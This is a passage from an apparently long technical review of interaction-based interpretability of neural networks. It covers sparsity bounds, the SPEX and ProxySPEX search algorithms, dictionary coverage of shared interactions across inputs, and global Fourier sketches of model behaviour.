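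Many of the counted interactions are also specific to one trained network. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of the image classifier VGG-16 on separate halves of a data set and compared their interactions on the same inputs. In one network, only 42.7 percent of the positive effect and 31.6 percent of the negative effect came from interactions that were also salient, with the same sign, in the other. The shared proportion exceeded 70 percent for single features but fell to about a third by order six. A short list of interactions for one input may therefore describe that network well without revealing much about what any good network must learn from the data.

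### Monotonicity, smoothness and the bound

Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for the low counts. It uses only the average output $\bar v^{(k)}$ over all masks that keep exactly $k$ of the $n$ features. They impose two criteria on this sequence of averages:

- Monotonicity: $\bar v^{(k)}$ rises with $k$, so the network becomes more confident, on average, as more of the input is visible.
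- Smoothness: the size of the step from one average to the next changes by at most $C/n$ for some constant $C$, so no single additional feature makes a sudden difference on average.

If the sizes of all effects on an input add up to some total, at most that total divided by $\varepsilon$ of them can exceed a threshold $\varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues estimate the total from the averages. They first add up the effects of each order with their signs, and define $M$ as the smallest sum of these net amounts that reproduces the averages within the tolerance. Positive and negative effects of the same order cancel in the net amounts, so they divide by $\eta$, the share that survives the cancellation. The bound on the number of salient interactions is

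$$U = \frac{M}{\eta\,\varepsilon}.$$

In their experiments, $\eta$ averaged 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image classifiers. With $M = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, for example, these averages would give upper bounds of 133 and 202 salient interactions. The bound would be below 500 whenever $\eta$ is above 0.1, which was true of 96.6 percent of inputs for language models and 86.9 percent for image classifiers.

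The two criteria don't limit the count unless $\eta$ is reasonably large. Suppose a model with ten features outputs $k/10$ when $k$ of them are present, except that when exactly five are present, the output is 0.1 higher for half of the 252 possible selections and 0.1 lower for the other half. The averages still rise in ten equal steps, so the input meets both criteria. Yet the Harsanyi formula gives at least 382 effects of size 0.1 or more, one for each of the 10 single features, 252 sets of five and 120 sets of seven. Almost all of these effects cancel within their order, so $\eta$ falls below 0.03 and the bound exceeds the number of possible sets.

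Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they measure $\eta$ rather than derive it. Measuring it requires extracting the interactions, and once we have those we can count them directly. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining low counts than for predicting the count in a new model. Training can also change $\eta$. In the 2026 study of fine-tuning (further training of a finished language model on a narrower task), roughly the first thousand steps removed many interactions whose positive and negative effects largely cancelled. Longer training then added new interactions of this kind, mostly of high order.

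The earlier proof by Ren and colleagues also assumes monotonicity, but instead of smoothness it limits how fast the average output may fall as features are removed. If a share $r$ of the features remains, the average output must be at least $r^p$ times its previous value. They measured $p$ at around 0.9 to 1.5 in the three language models. At $p = 1.5$, keeping half of the features must preserve at least 35 percent of the average output. The resulting bound grows polynomially with $n$ instead of exponentially, but it also involves dividing by the share that survives cancellation. The proof also assumes a maximum interaction order, which was nine in the experiments with ten words, so this assumption excluded only the set of all ten.

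For the three language models, the bound averaged between 184 and 293 interactions, roughly six to seven times the actual counts. Monotonicity held on 84.5 to 89.9 percent of 1,000 sentences. The remaining sentences had moderately more interactions; for LLaMA-7B, the average was 79.7 without monotonicity and 50.7 with it. Counts can therefore be low without monotonicity, and something other than the proof must explain those cases.

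### SPEX: searching inputs with a thousand features

Computing all effects on ten features takes 1,024 runs of the model, and a text of 1,000 words would take $2^{1000}$. SPEX, a four-step algorithm by Kang and colleagues, avoids this by assuming that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and choosing masks that identify them.

1. Choose masks in a structured way. Form eight random groups of words, where each word joins each group with probability one half. For every one of the $2^8 = 256$ possible selections of groups, keep the words that belong to an odd number of the selected groups and mask the rest. Do this three times with new groups.
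2. Run the model on the masks and take a Fourier transform of each batch of 256 outputs. This gives 256 sums, or bins, and every Fourier coefficient of the full function falls into exactly one bin. The bin depends on whether each group contains an odd or even number of the words in the coefficient's set. If there are 100 large coefficients, each has about a 68 percent chance of being the only large one in its bin.
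3. Identify the set behind each such bin. Repeat the 256 runs with a fixed selection of words switched in every mask, so that kept words become masked and vice versa. The sign of a coefficient changes if this selection contains an odd number of its words, and otherwise stays the same. For example, the coefficient of "not" and "good" changes sign when we switch only "not", but not when we switch both. The pattern of signs over many such selections reveals the set.
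4. Subtract the identified coefficients from their bins in the other two batches. A bin that held two large coefficients may now hold only one, which makes that one identifiable too. Continue until nothing new appears.

Small coefficients in the same bin disturb some of the signs, so Kang and colleagues take the selections in step 3 from a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications. With their setting, the code can correct about five errors, and every word in a set uses up one of them. The method is therefore unlikely to find interactions among many more than five words, and its results aren't independent evidence that such interactions are absent.

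SPEX was tested on DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews, using 20 reviews from each length range. The next table gives the average number of coefficients SPEX found and the fit on 10,000 random masks per review. The last column gives the fit of a formula that uses only single words.

| Words in the review | Fourier coefficients found | $R^2$ of the SPEX formula | $R^2$ with single words only |
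|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 369.9 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 16–31 | 208.7 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 32–63 | 149.7 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 64–127 | 118.4 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| 128–255 | 113.5 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 256–511 | 100.4 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 512–1,013 | 86.1 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 81.7 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The number of coefficients falls as the reviews get longer, but this does not show that the model treats long reviews more simply, because the fit also falls and the search uses the same 768 bins at every length. The unexplained 29 percent of the variance in the longest reviews could come from a few coefficients that the search missed or from many thousands of tiny ones. Only the shortest reviews have a complete fit, and there the formula is hardly sparse, using 37 percent of all possible coefficients on average.

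Single words account for a large part of the fit on reviews, but question answering depends more on combinations. HotpotQA is a test in which the answer requires facts from several articles. On sets of 8 to 15 HotpotQA sentences, a formula that used only single sentences fit a language model's output with an $R^2$ of 0.38. Adding pairs raised it to 0.63, triples to 0.77 and sets of four to 0.84, while SPEX reached 0.87 with 108.3 coefficients. With 64 to 127 sentences, SPEX reached 0.63 with 73.0 coefficients. These experiments show that a short formula captures much of the model's behaviour under masking on long inputs, but they don't give the total number of interactions.

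In a case study of interactions on a single input, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1 percent of the time. SPEX found a harmful interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that the model had memorised the usual puzzle. For a second model, Llama 3.2 3B, many words in the final sentence had negative effects, and removing that sentence raised accuracy from 11.8 to 20.8 percent. This result is better evidence than the memorisation interpretation, because removing the sentence tests whether its words were hurting the model's accuracy.

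### ProxySPEX: fitting trees to the masked outputs

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for an input with 100 features. ProxySPEX, an algorithm by Butler and colleagues, needs about a tenth as many. It trains a less compute-intensive model to approximate the masked function, then extracts the interactions from that model.

1. Draw masks at random and record the model's output on each.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees to these outputs. This is a sum of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. Cross-validation, which tests each setting on masks left out of the fit, determines the number and depth of the trees.
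3. Calculate the exact Fourier coefficients of the trees with the method of Gorji and colleagues, and keep only the largest.
4. Optionally, fit the sizes of the remaining coefficients to the recorded outputs again, if cross-validation shows that this improves the predictions.

A thousand trees of depth five could have up to about a million Fourier coefficients. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 were enough to match the fit of much larger formulas, for film reviews of 256 to 512 words and for captioned images with 60 to 85 features. We can therefore shorten the trees' imitation of the model greatly with little loss, but the model itself may have more than 200 interactions, since the trees reproduce its output imperfectly.

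The trees work well because the large coefficients usually form a hierarchy, in which a set with a large coefficient has subsets with large coefficients too. Butler and colleagues took 20 samples from the review and image tasks and ran SPEX until its formula reached an $R^2$ above 0.9. They then listed the sets with the $k$ largest coefficients and computed, for each set, the share of its subsets with one feature fewer that were also on the list. This share averaged more than 80 percent for every $k$ they tried. Nearly all the sets could also be built one feature at a time without leaving the list. A stricter measure, which requires every subset to be on the list, fell as $k$ grew.

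Some of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier form itself. Suppose a model responds only when five particular words are all present. It has one AND interaction, among all five words, and none among smaller sets, but all 32 Fourier coefficients for subsets of the five words have the same non-zero size. If we keep all 32, every subset measure is 100 percent. The hierarchy helps explain why ProxySPEX needs fewer runs, but it doesn't show that a model's AND interactions build on smaller ones.

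ProxySPEX also cannot test the hierarchy it relies on. Butler and colleagues built artificial functions from ten random sets of five features, without any of their subsets, and the boosted trees performed poorly on them. A tree grows by choosing one feature at a time, and in such a function no single feature has any average effect until the tree has split on the other four. If a language model contained interactions like this, a poor fit on new masks might indicate that something was missing, but the trees would not identify the missing sets.

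### When an input has many interactions

Ren and colleagues describe five situations in which AND interactions are not sparse, including one where the output contains random noise. An interaction of order $k$ combines $2^k$ outputs, so the variance of its noise is $2^k$ times that of a single output. Suppose there are ten features and each output has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 percent of the gap between the full and fully masked outputs. The noise alone would push about 700 of the 1,023 AND effects past a threshold of 2 percent of that gap. A trained network usually gives the same output each time for the same input, but small irregular differences between its outputs on masked versions have the same effect. Ren and colleagues recommend estimating and removing such noise before counting interactions.

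In three other situations the output depends on a pattern spread over all the features:

- The output is +1 or −1 depending on whether the number of visible features is odd or even.
- The output is a periodic function, such as the sine of the sum of the features.
- The task is to decide whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones.

Ren and colleagues consider the first of these untypical of real classification, and all three break the monotonicity assumption. Their view may be fair for tasks such as recognising motorbikes, but these cases still show that an accurate model can have many AND interactions. A network that solves the third task perfectly may need every possible AND interaction.

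The remaining situation is more ordinary. A network might recognise the sky if at least one of several patches is blue. This is a single OR interaction, but an OR of $m$ features turns into $2^m - 1$ AND interactions, with effects of alternating sign:

$$\text{OR}(x_1,\dots,x_m) = \sum_{\emptyset \ne S \subseteq \{1,\dots,m\}} (-1)^{|S|+1} \prod_{i \in S} x_i.$$

An OR of two features is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, where the last term corrects for double counting when both are present. Ren and colleagues suggest treating a large OR as one concept and removing it before counting the remaining AND interactions.

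The Fourier form has its own version of the problem. An AND of the features in a set $S$ with $k$ members is

$$\prod_{i \in S} x_i = \frac{1}{2^k}\sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|T|}\chi_T(x),$$

where $\chi_T$ is the parity function of $T$. The single AND interaction spreads over $2^k$ Fourier coefficients, each of size $2^{-k}$. The next table compares four functions of ten on/off features and includes the constant in every count.

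| Function of ten features | Non-zero AND terms | Non-zero Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the ten | 10, each of size 1 | 11, of size 5 and 0.5 |
| 1 if all are present, otherwise 0 | 1, of size 1 | 1,024, each of size 1/1,024 |
| 1 if any is present, otherwise 0 | 1,023, each of size 1 | 1,024, all but the constant of size 1/1,024 |
| +1 if an even number are present, otherwise −1 | 1,024, of sizes 1 to 1,024 | 1, of size 1 |

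A function can therefore have one term in one form and a thousand in the other. The Shanghai and Berkeley counts measure different quantities, so neither can be used to check the other.

The two forms also treat interactions among many words differently when we judge a formula by its fit. Suppose a model adds one point if a certain word is present and another point if ten other words are all present. A random mask that keeps each word with probability one half preserves all ten in one case out of 1,024. A formula that includes only the single word therefore has an $R^2$ of 0.996 over all masks, yet it predicts about 1 on the full input, where the true output is 2. A search that keeps the largest AND effects would find both interactions, but one that keeps the largest Fourier coefficients would miss the second almost entirely.

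### What the researchers choose before counting

The baseline can change the count just as much. In the earlier example of a model that multiplies two numbers, changing the baseline from 0 to 1 raised the count from one interaction to three. With ten numbers, each equal to 2, the same change raises the count from one to 1,023, because every non-empty set then has an effect of 1. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues replaced the internal values of an image block or a word with a fixed baseline vector. Cheng and colleagues used average values for images and acknowledged that such settings can introduce bias.

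A threshold that depends on the largest effect causes a different problem. Ren and colleagues counted an interaction in a language model if its effect was more than 5 percent of the largest on the same input, and used 10 percent for a small network on tabular data. If an input has one effect of size 100 and 200 effects of size 4, the 5 percent threshold is 5 and only one interaction is counted, although the smaller effects add up to 800. Without the large effect, the threshold would drop to 0.2 and the count would rise to 200. One strong word can therefore make a text look simple even if all the other effects stay the same. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using a fixed threshold, but their counts still depend on the choice of 2 percent.

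Dividing an input into a small number of parts limits how many interactions can be found. Zhang and colleagues mask only ten of the 25 blocks of an image layer, and the other fifteen always stay visible. If every block and every pair of blocks had its own effect, there would be 325 interactions, but masking only ten blocks would reveal at most 55. The effect of a pair with one maskable block and one always-visible block would appear as part of the maskable block's single effect, and the effects of pairs of always-visible blocks would become part of the constant. Grouping words into phrases has a similar result, because any interaction among the words of one phrase then looks like the effect of a single feature.

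Like Zhang and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues choose the split between AND and OR interactions that gives the sparsest result. When analyzing a network's inner layers, they also allow a correction to each output, of up to about 4 percent of the gap between the full and fully masked outputs, to absorb what they regard as noise. Zhang and colleagues use a tolerance for much the same purpose. The resulting count therefore shows how few interactions are enough for a good fit, and the model may have many more effects that fall within the tolerance.

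The finding is still informative despite these choices. Random outputs would not allow such short formulas, and two groups using different methods both find that a small part of the possible terms reproduces much of what a network does when we mask its input. But the researchers obtained every count and fit from masked versions of the input they were explaining. A formula for one film review covers up to $2^n$ versions of that review and does not apply to other reviews.

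Ren and colleagues argue that inputs must share interactions, because otherwise the network would have an "explosively large" number of them. This assumes that a network can't contain a very large number of interactions. The pair-weight model has 499,500 interactions overall and ten per text, and it needs only one weight for each interaction. Whether real networks are similar is an empirical question, which Zhang and colleagues began to test by building dictionaries of the interactions that recur across inputs.

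## Do different inputs use the same interactions?

In the few cases researchers have measured, inputs of the same kind share many of their interactions. A fixed list of 100 interactions contained 83 percent of the salient ones for an average photograph of a person with glasses, and another list of 100 contained 69 percent for an average motorbike shape. Each test used inputs from a single category, all made up of the same nine parts, which makes sharing much more likely than it would be among unrelated sentences, for example.

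### Dictionary coverage

Li and Zhang introduced the test in 2023. They extracted the active set $\Omega_x$ of each input in a category, counted the inputs on which each interaction was salient, and put the $k$ most frequent interactions into a dictionary $D_k$. Dictionary coverage is the average share of an input's active set that is in the dictionary:

$$\rho(k) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{|D_k \cap \Omega_x|}{|\Omega_x|}\right].$$

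If an input has four salient interactions and three are in the dictionary, its share is 75 percent. The average weights every input equally, however many salient interactions it has, and ignores effect sizes. For example, a face with 33 covered interactions of size 1 and 7 uncovered ones of size 0.1 would have a share of 82.5 percent, although the uncovered interactions make up only 2 percent of the total effect. An input can also have a high share when the few interactions missing from the dictionary have large effects.

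Li and Zhang tested networks for tables, images and 3D shapes, each time pooling inputs from one category. Dictionaries of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60 to 80 percent of the salient interactions. For this test they raised the threshold for a salient interaction from 5 to 10 percent of the largest effect on the same input. With the 5 percent threshold, similar coverage required 40 to 150 interactions.

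They also checked whether a shared interaction pushes the score in the same direction on different inputs. For each interaction, they computed the share of inputs with the more common sign, counting only inputs on which the interaction was salient. The average share, weighted by activation frequency, was usually above 0.8. The minimum possible share is 0.5, so at 0.8 the same features still push the other way on a fair number of inputs. An interaction that is salient on only one input always scores 1, so a long tail of rare interactions would raise the average.

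Some of the sharing follows from the choice of inputs. In the tic-tac-toe data, for example, the network has to recognise boards where player X has won, which can happen along any of eight lines. Li and Zhang pooled only boards with three Xs in the middle row. Those three squares determine the answer, so the network can use the same triple on every board. If they had pooled all the winning boards, the network might have needed a different triple for each line.

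### How much sharing is 83 percent?

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with a fixed threshold for all inputs of a model. They tested ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 50 faces with glasses from the CelebA collection, and PointNet on 100 motorbikes from the ShapeNet collection. People had marked one set of nine parts on every face (forehead, eyes, nose, cheeks, mouth, chin and hair) and another set of nine on every motorbike. Nine parts give 1,024 candidate interactions, so the dictionary of 100 contains about a tenth of them.

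The table compares the results with those expected by chance. The rows marked with an asterisk use the illustrative assumption that every input has 40 salient interactions. Calculating the smallest possible pooled set requires only that all active sets are the same size.

| | Faces | Motorbikes |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs pooled | 50 | 100 |
| Measured coverage of the 100 most frequent interactions | 83.0% | 68.7% |
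| Coverage of 100 interactions picked at random | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Coverage of the 100 most frequent if all active sets were random* | about 23% | about 19% |
| Smallest pooled set that fits the measured coverage | 121 | 146 |
| Largest pooled set that fits the measured coverage* | 440 | 1,024 |

A random dictionary is too easy a comparison, because Zhang and colleagues built each dictionary from the same inputs they scored it on. Even if every active set were random, some interactions would occur more often than others by luck, and those would end up in the dictionary. This selection raises the chance level to roughly 20 percent. The measured figures are still far higher, so the networks do reuse interactions.

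It is less clear whether inputs share particular interactions or just tend to use small sets. Nine single parts and 36 pairs make 90 candidates if each can be an AND or an OR, so a dictionary of 100 can hold them all. Coverage would then be 100 percent even if each face used a different random selection of 40 from these 90. A better comparison would be a dictionary of all the smallest sets, which can be listed without looking at any inputs.

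High coverage also doesn't mean that two inputs have similar active sets. If a face has 40 salient interactions, about 33 of them are in the dictionary, so the average dictionary entry is salient on only a third of the faces. Two faces might share as little as a quarter of their interactions. In model A from the first section, by contrast, every entry has a frequency of 1 and any two inputs share all their interactions.

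The other 17 percent for faces and 31 percent for motorbikes come from less frequent interactions. We can't infer much from coverage about how many there are. None can be more frequent than the average entry in the dictionary, so there must be at least 21 for faces and 46 for motorbikes. But each might be salient on only one or two inputs, so the pooled set for motorbikes could be anywhere from 146 interactions to all 1,024.

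The tests also leave out the main reason a pooled set might grow. In the pair-weight model, different texts use different interactions because they contain different words, whereas every motorbike in the test has all nine parts. If we restricted the pair-weight model to nine words that appear in every text, it would use the same 36 pairs each time and have 100 percent coverage, even though it would still have 499,500 interactions over its whole vocabulary. High coverage on nine aligned parts is therefore good evidence about motorbikes but weak evidence about inputs that contain different features. A network that classifies many kinds of object may also need a separate dictionary for each kind.

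### Noisy data and memorised examples

Li and Zhang expected a network to share fewer interactions when its training data contained errors, because it would have to memorise the wrong examples one by one. They tested this on a small network that predicts location from wifi signal strengths. They randomised some of the training labels, trained a new network at each noise level, and built new dictionaries. With substantial label noise, dictionaries of the same size covered much less of the active sets, and an interaction's effects agreed in sign less often. Both measures also fell when they mixed random noise into the inputs instead of changing the labels.

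This fits the idea that memorised examples have interactions of their own, but noisy training may instead add many small effects to every input. Suppose an input has 30 interactions in the dictionary and 10 outside it, so 75 percent of its interactions are in the dictionary. If noise adds 30 more outside the dictionary, that share falls to 43 percent, although the input still uses the same 30 shared interactions. To tell the two explanations apart, we would have to look at the mislabelled examples separately.

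In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave wrong labels to 0.17 percent of the training images and compared the interactions on 100 mislabelled images with those on 100 correctly labelled ones. The networks used interactions of much higher order, meaning interactions among more patches, on the mislabelled images. Different images are less likely to share high-order interactions, because ten image patches form only 45 pairs but 252 sets of five. Two images that each rely on a few sets of five would rarely have any in common by chance.

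The same study compared average interactions on training images with those on test images of the same category and found that they became less similar as the order rose. Li and Zhang found a related pattern when they slightly altered images of the digit three to mislead a network. The relative sensitivity of the effects was 0.81 for single features, 0.94 for pairs, and 14.89 for sets of six. High-order interactions on one image therefore poorly predict those on even a slightly altered copy.

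Some of this instability is probably measurement error, which also grows with the order of an interaction. The result for mislabelled images is harder to explain this way, because the networks and the method were the same for both groups. Memorised examples may well account for part of the tail, but high order is only indirect evidence of this. A more direct test would be to measure the share of a mislabelled image's interactions that are salient on no other image.

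### Counting interactions in click predictions

Each column of a table has the same meaning in every row, so researchers don't need to mark the parts of each input by hand. In *Feature Interaction Interpretability*, Tsang, Cheng and colleagues (2020) applied their method, GLIDER, to AutoInt, a neural network that uses tabular data to predict whether a user will click on an online advertisement. GLIDER runs an interaction detector separately on each of 1,000 inputs and counts how often it finds each set of columns.

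For each input, the detector draws 5,000 masked versions and trains a small neural network to predict AutoInt's output from the columns that remain. Columns with large weights into the same hidden unit of this network are likely to interact, so the detector treats them as candidate interactions. It then adds the candidates to a simple formula one at a time until the formula's predictions stop improving.

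On the Criteo data, which have 39 columns, the most frequent interaction appeared on 691 of the 1,000 inputs. On the Avazu data, which have 23 columns, the most frequent interaction was between the device's internet address and the hour, and it appeared on 525. Tsang and colleagues attribute this pair to time zones, since the hour is in universal time and users in different places are awake at different hours. If the detector had picked pairs and triples at random, the top count would have exceeded 25 for Criteo, or 71 for Avazu, less than 5 percent of the time.

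These counts rule out random picking, but a detector that makes the same mistake on many inputs would also produce high counts. Testing whether the interactions help predict new data is a better check. Tsang and colleagues added 40 frequent interactions from Criteo as extra features to another click model, DeepFM. Its log loss, a penalty for wrong probabilities, fell from 0.4436 to 0.4420, and researchers in this field consider an improvement of 0.001 worthwhile. On Avazu, adding ten interactions lowered the loss only from 0.3804 to 0.3802, so the evidence that frequent detections are real is stronger for Criteo.

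Even the most frequent interaction was absent on 309 of the Criteo inputs and 475 of the Avazu inputs. The second most frequent Avazu interaction appeared on only 235 inputs, and the counts then fell slowly to 179 for the tenth. The top ten together account for about 2.3 detections per input. AutoInt therefore seems to have one very common interaction on these data and a broad group of moderately common ones, with no clear cutoff between that group and the rarer ones.

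Part of this spread arises because GLIDER counts only exact matches. Four of the other nine sets in the top ten contain the internet address and the hour plus one or two more columns. Because GLIDER defines interactions by exclusion, an input with one of these larger sets also has the interaction between the address and the hour, but GLIDER doesn't count that pair if the detector lists only the larger set. This can split one dependency into several entries, which makes the pooled set larger and each interaction rarer.

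### Columns and values, positions and words

Whether two inputs share an interaction depends on what we treat as a feature. In the Avazu data, "internet address and hour" is a single pair of columns for all users, and there are 253 such pairs. We could instead treat each address, website or hour as a feature that is either present or absent. The data would then have 1,544,428 features and up to 1.2 trillion pairs, and two users would seldom share one. AutoInt would be the same model in both cases.

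The sizes of the effects still depend on the individual values. When Tsang and colleagues added the 40 Criteo interactions to DeepFM, they gave each common combination of values its own parameters, about 0.8 million in total. A short list of column sets may therefore meet the weaker version of global sparsity, which fixes only the sets, but still require a very long table of effects.

To compare interactions across texts, we have to match them by either position or word. Matching by position can miss shared interactions, because "never fails" at the start of one review and in the middle of another count as two different interactions. It can also count unrelated interactions as shared, because the second and third words of every review form the same feature set, whatever those words are.

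In a network that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, Tsang and colleagues treated interactions as the same if they involved the same words in the same order, even with other words in between. They first collected word pairs that the detector found more than once in one set of reviews. For each pair, they then ran the detector on 40 sentences that contained both words, taken from another collection.

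| Words, in this order | Sentences with a detected interaction, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| never, fails | 36 |
| too, bad | 30 |
| very, funny | 29 |
| not, good | 27 |
| not, bad | 25 |

This test used new sentences, so it is fairer than scoring a dictionary on the inputs that produced it. But the pairs are the best of a preselected group, so an ordinary word pair would probably do worse.

The test also differs from activation frequency because it counts only the sentences that contain both words. "Never fails" has an interaction on 90 percent of those sentences, but they are rare. If one sentence in 5,000 contains both words, the activation frequency is only 0.018 percent. The pooled set can also be large even when every interaction is perfectly reliable by this test. In the pair-weight model, each of the half a million pairs is salient whenever both of its words are present.

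Matching interactions by words still ignores context. Li and Zhang analysed the sentence "It is not too fast and not too slow" with another sentiment network. The first "not too" had an effect of 6.49 and the second 4.87. If we count both as one interaction, the size of its effect depends on where it occurs.

### Different outputs for different inputs

Two inputs with matching features share an interaction only if the effects are on the same output. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) follow the common practice of measuring the log odds of each input's own correct class. With two classes, the effects remain comparable because the log odds of one class are the negative of the other's, so switching classes changes only the sign of each effect. With more than two classes, effects measured on inputs from different classes are not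 comparable. The dictionary tests avoid this problem by pooling inputs from only one category, so they cannot measure sharing between categories.

For language models, researchers often measure the log odds of the next word, so the output changes with every prompt. In one of Li and Zhang's examples, a sentence about where Isaac Newton was born, the word "village" had an effect of 2.07 on the prediction "Abbot". In another, "Diabetes" had an effect of 3.10 on the prediction "glucoses". If "village" appeared in the second prompt too, its effect there would be on the prediction of a different word, so comparing the two effects would be meaningless. To compare prompts, we would need one output for all of them, such as the score for the answer "yes".

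A threshold that depends on the largest effect on each input can also hide shared interactions, because a pair with the same effect on two inputs may be salient on only one.

### Different lists for the same behaviour

Searching for the sparsest mixture of ANDs and ORs can produce different lists of interactions for two inputs that the model treats identically. Ren, Zhang and colleagues split each masked output into an AND part and an OR part,

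$$v_{\text{and}}(x_T) = \tfrac12 v(x_T) + \gamma_T, \qquad v_{\text{or}}(x_T) = \tfrac12 v(x_T) - \gamma_T,$$

and look for the values of $\gamma_T$ that make the total size of all effects as small as possible. They do this separately for each input. With ten features, there are 1,024 values to choose.

More than one description can have the smallest total size. Suppose a model has two features and gives 0 when both are masked, 1 when either is present alone, and 1.5 when both are present. We can describe it with an OR of size 1 and an AND of size 0.5, or with an OR of size 0.5 and an effect of 0.5 for each single feature. Both descriptions have a total size of 1.5, which is the smallest possible because the effects must add up to 1.5 when both features are present. If the search returns the first description for one input and the second for another with the same outputs, the inputs appear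 to share only the OR.

Zhang and colleagues extracted a mixture of ANDs and ORs for each face and motorbike. More than one mixture can fit the same input, so the true amount of sharing may be higher than their coverage figures. The Harsanyi formula has only one solution for each input, so using it without ORs would remove this source of error, but the lists would be longer.

### How false detections enlarge the pooled set

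Errors in the list for one input do much more damage once we pool many inputs. Suppose a model uses the same ten interactions on every input, out of 1,000 candidates. A detector finds all ten each time but also reports each of the other 990 by mistake on 1 percent of inputs. The list for a single input then has about 20 entries, only half of them real. The pooled set has about 638 members after 100 inputs and practically all 1,000 after 1,000 inputs. A model with perfect global sparsity would thus appear to have a long tail of rarely used interactions.

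We can't tell from frequency alone whether a tail of rare interactions is real. Frequency separates the real interactions from the mistakes in this example because the real ones appear on every input. But if we discard everything rare, we also discard any real interaction that occurs on 1 percent of inputs.

False detections are common enough to matter. Tsang and colleagues tested their detector on models trained on artificial data with a single true interaction. For boosted trees, the detector always ranked a strong interaction first, but it ranked one ten times weaker first only 30 percent of the time on average. For neural networks, it nearly always found even the weak interaction. Tsang and colleagues also say that masking can cause false detections, because masked inputs can be unlike anything the model saw in training and may cause erratic outputs.

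Some of these errors come from random sampling. If we run the detector again on the same input with new masks, real interactions should reappear and most chance detections should not. This check doesn't help when researchers calculate the effects from all possible masks, as in the dictionary tests, because a small irregularity in the network's outputs then produces the same false interaction each time. In their study of fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues fit a small correction to remove such noise. A correction that is too weak leaves noise in the tail, but one that is too strong may remove rare interactions that are real.

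### Overlap between prompts in language models

No published study appears to report dictionary coverage across different prompts for a language model. Zhang and colleagues extracted interactions from 100 sentences, but they compared two models on the same sentence and did not compare sentences with each other. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) also compared models, and found that most interactions were common to both models on some prompts, while most belonged to only one model on others. Those found in only one model were usually numerous and resembled noise. If the interactions that occur on few prompts are similar, many of them may be weak and unimportant, but a comparison between models can't establish that.

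The closest evidence about prompts is a case study in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026). A language model received the same question in two templates that differed only in capital letters, such as "Answer" and "ANSWER". It chose the correct option both times, yet many interactions changed in size or sign. Differences in output or feature meaning don't explain the change, since both stayed the same. This is only one example, and some of the affected interactions may have been noise. Still, if changing capital letters can alter the interactions this much, a set pooled over differently worded prompts could grow quickly even when the questions are the same.

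There are more measurements of overlap for circuits, the parts of a network that matter most for a task. These studies usually report the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of members two sets share divided by the number found in either set. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of one task, keeping the top 5 percent of the connections between components. The average overlaps were between 0.30 and 0.66, so two circuits of equal size would share about 46 to 80 percent of their connections. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that move information between words. On average, 73 percent of the heads it linked to a task were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding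 that different templates for one task led to systematically different circuits in three small language models.

The measured overlap between circuits depends heavily on the method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), one method gave overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 between the circuits of entirely different tasks in the Gemma-2 models. With another method, the average overlap between tasks fell from about 0.38 to almost zero as the circuits became smaller. An overlap of 0.66 between two variants of one task is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the same method gives for unrelated tasks.

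Two inputs can use the same circuit without sharing any interactions. For example, when the weights in the pair-weight model are products, the model can use one short formula, and so the same circuit, for all texts, but two texts with no words in common share no interactions.

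## Can one sparse formula describe the model on every input?

For some kinds of data, one sparse formula can come close to describing the model on every input. Researchers have fitted such formulas to models of proteins, DNA and computer settings, where every input has the same positions and each position takes one of a few values. Explanations from these formulas agree fairly well with explanations computed one input at a time. It is less certain how closely the formulas reproduce neural networks on realistic inputs, and nobody appears to have fitted one to a language model over free text.

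A global sketch is a single sparse formula that researchers fit once to the model over its whole input space and then use for every input. It is a harder test of global sparsity than dictionary coverage because it has to predict the model's output, including on inputs not used to fit it. A dictionary lists feature sets without specifying the size of each effect, so it can have full coverage even if no short formula predicts those sizes.

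### From one formula to many explanations

Building and using a global sketch takes three steps.

1. Run the model on inputs from its whole input space. SPEX only masks the words of one particular text, but here every feature can take any of its values.
2. Use the outputs to find the model's largest Fourier coefficients, and drop the rest.
3. For each prediction that needs an explanation, put the input's values into the formula and calculate its interactions or Shapley values. This takes no further runs of the model.

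For on/off features and a zero baseline, these coefficients, written $F(T)$, give the AND interactions of any input directly. If every feature of $S$ is on, then

$$I(S\,|\,x) = (-2)^{|S|}\sum_{T \supseteq S} F(T),$$

and otherwise the interaction is zero.

Suppose a model adds 4 points if features 1 and 2 are both on, and 2 points if feature 3 is on. Written in parity functions, its output is $2 - \chi_1 - \chi_2 - \chi_3 + \chi_{12}$, which has five non-zero coefficients out of eight. An input with only features 1 and 2 on has one interaction, between those two features, of size 4. An input with only feature 3 on also has one interaction, feature 3 by itself, of size 2. The two inputs share no interactions, but both interactions come from the same five coefficients.

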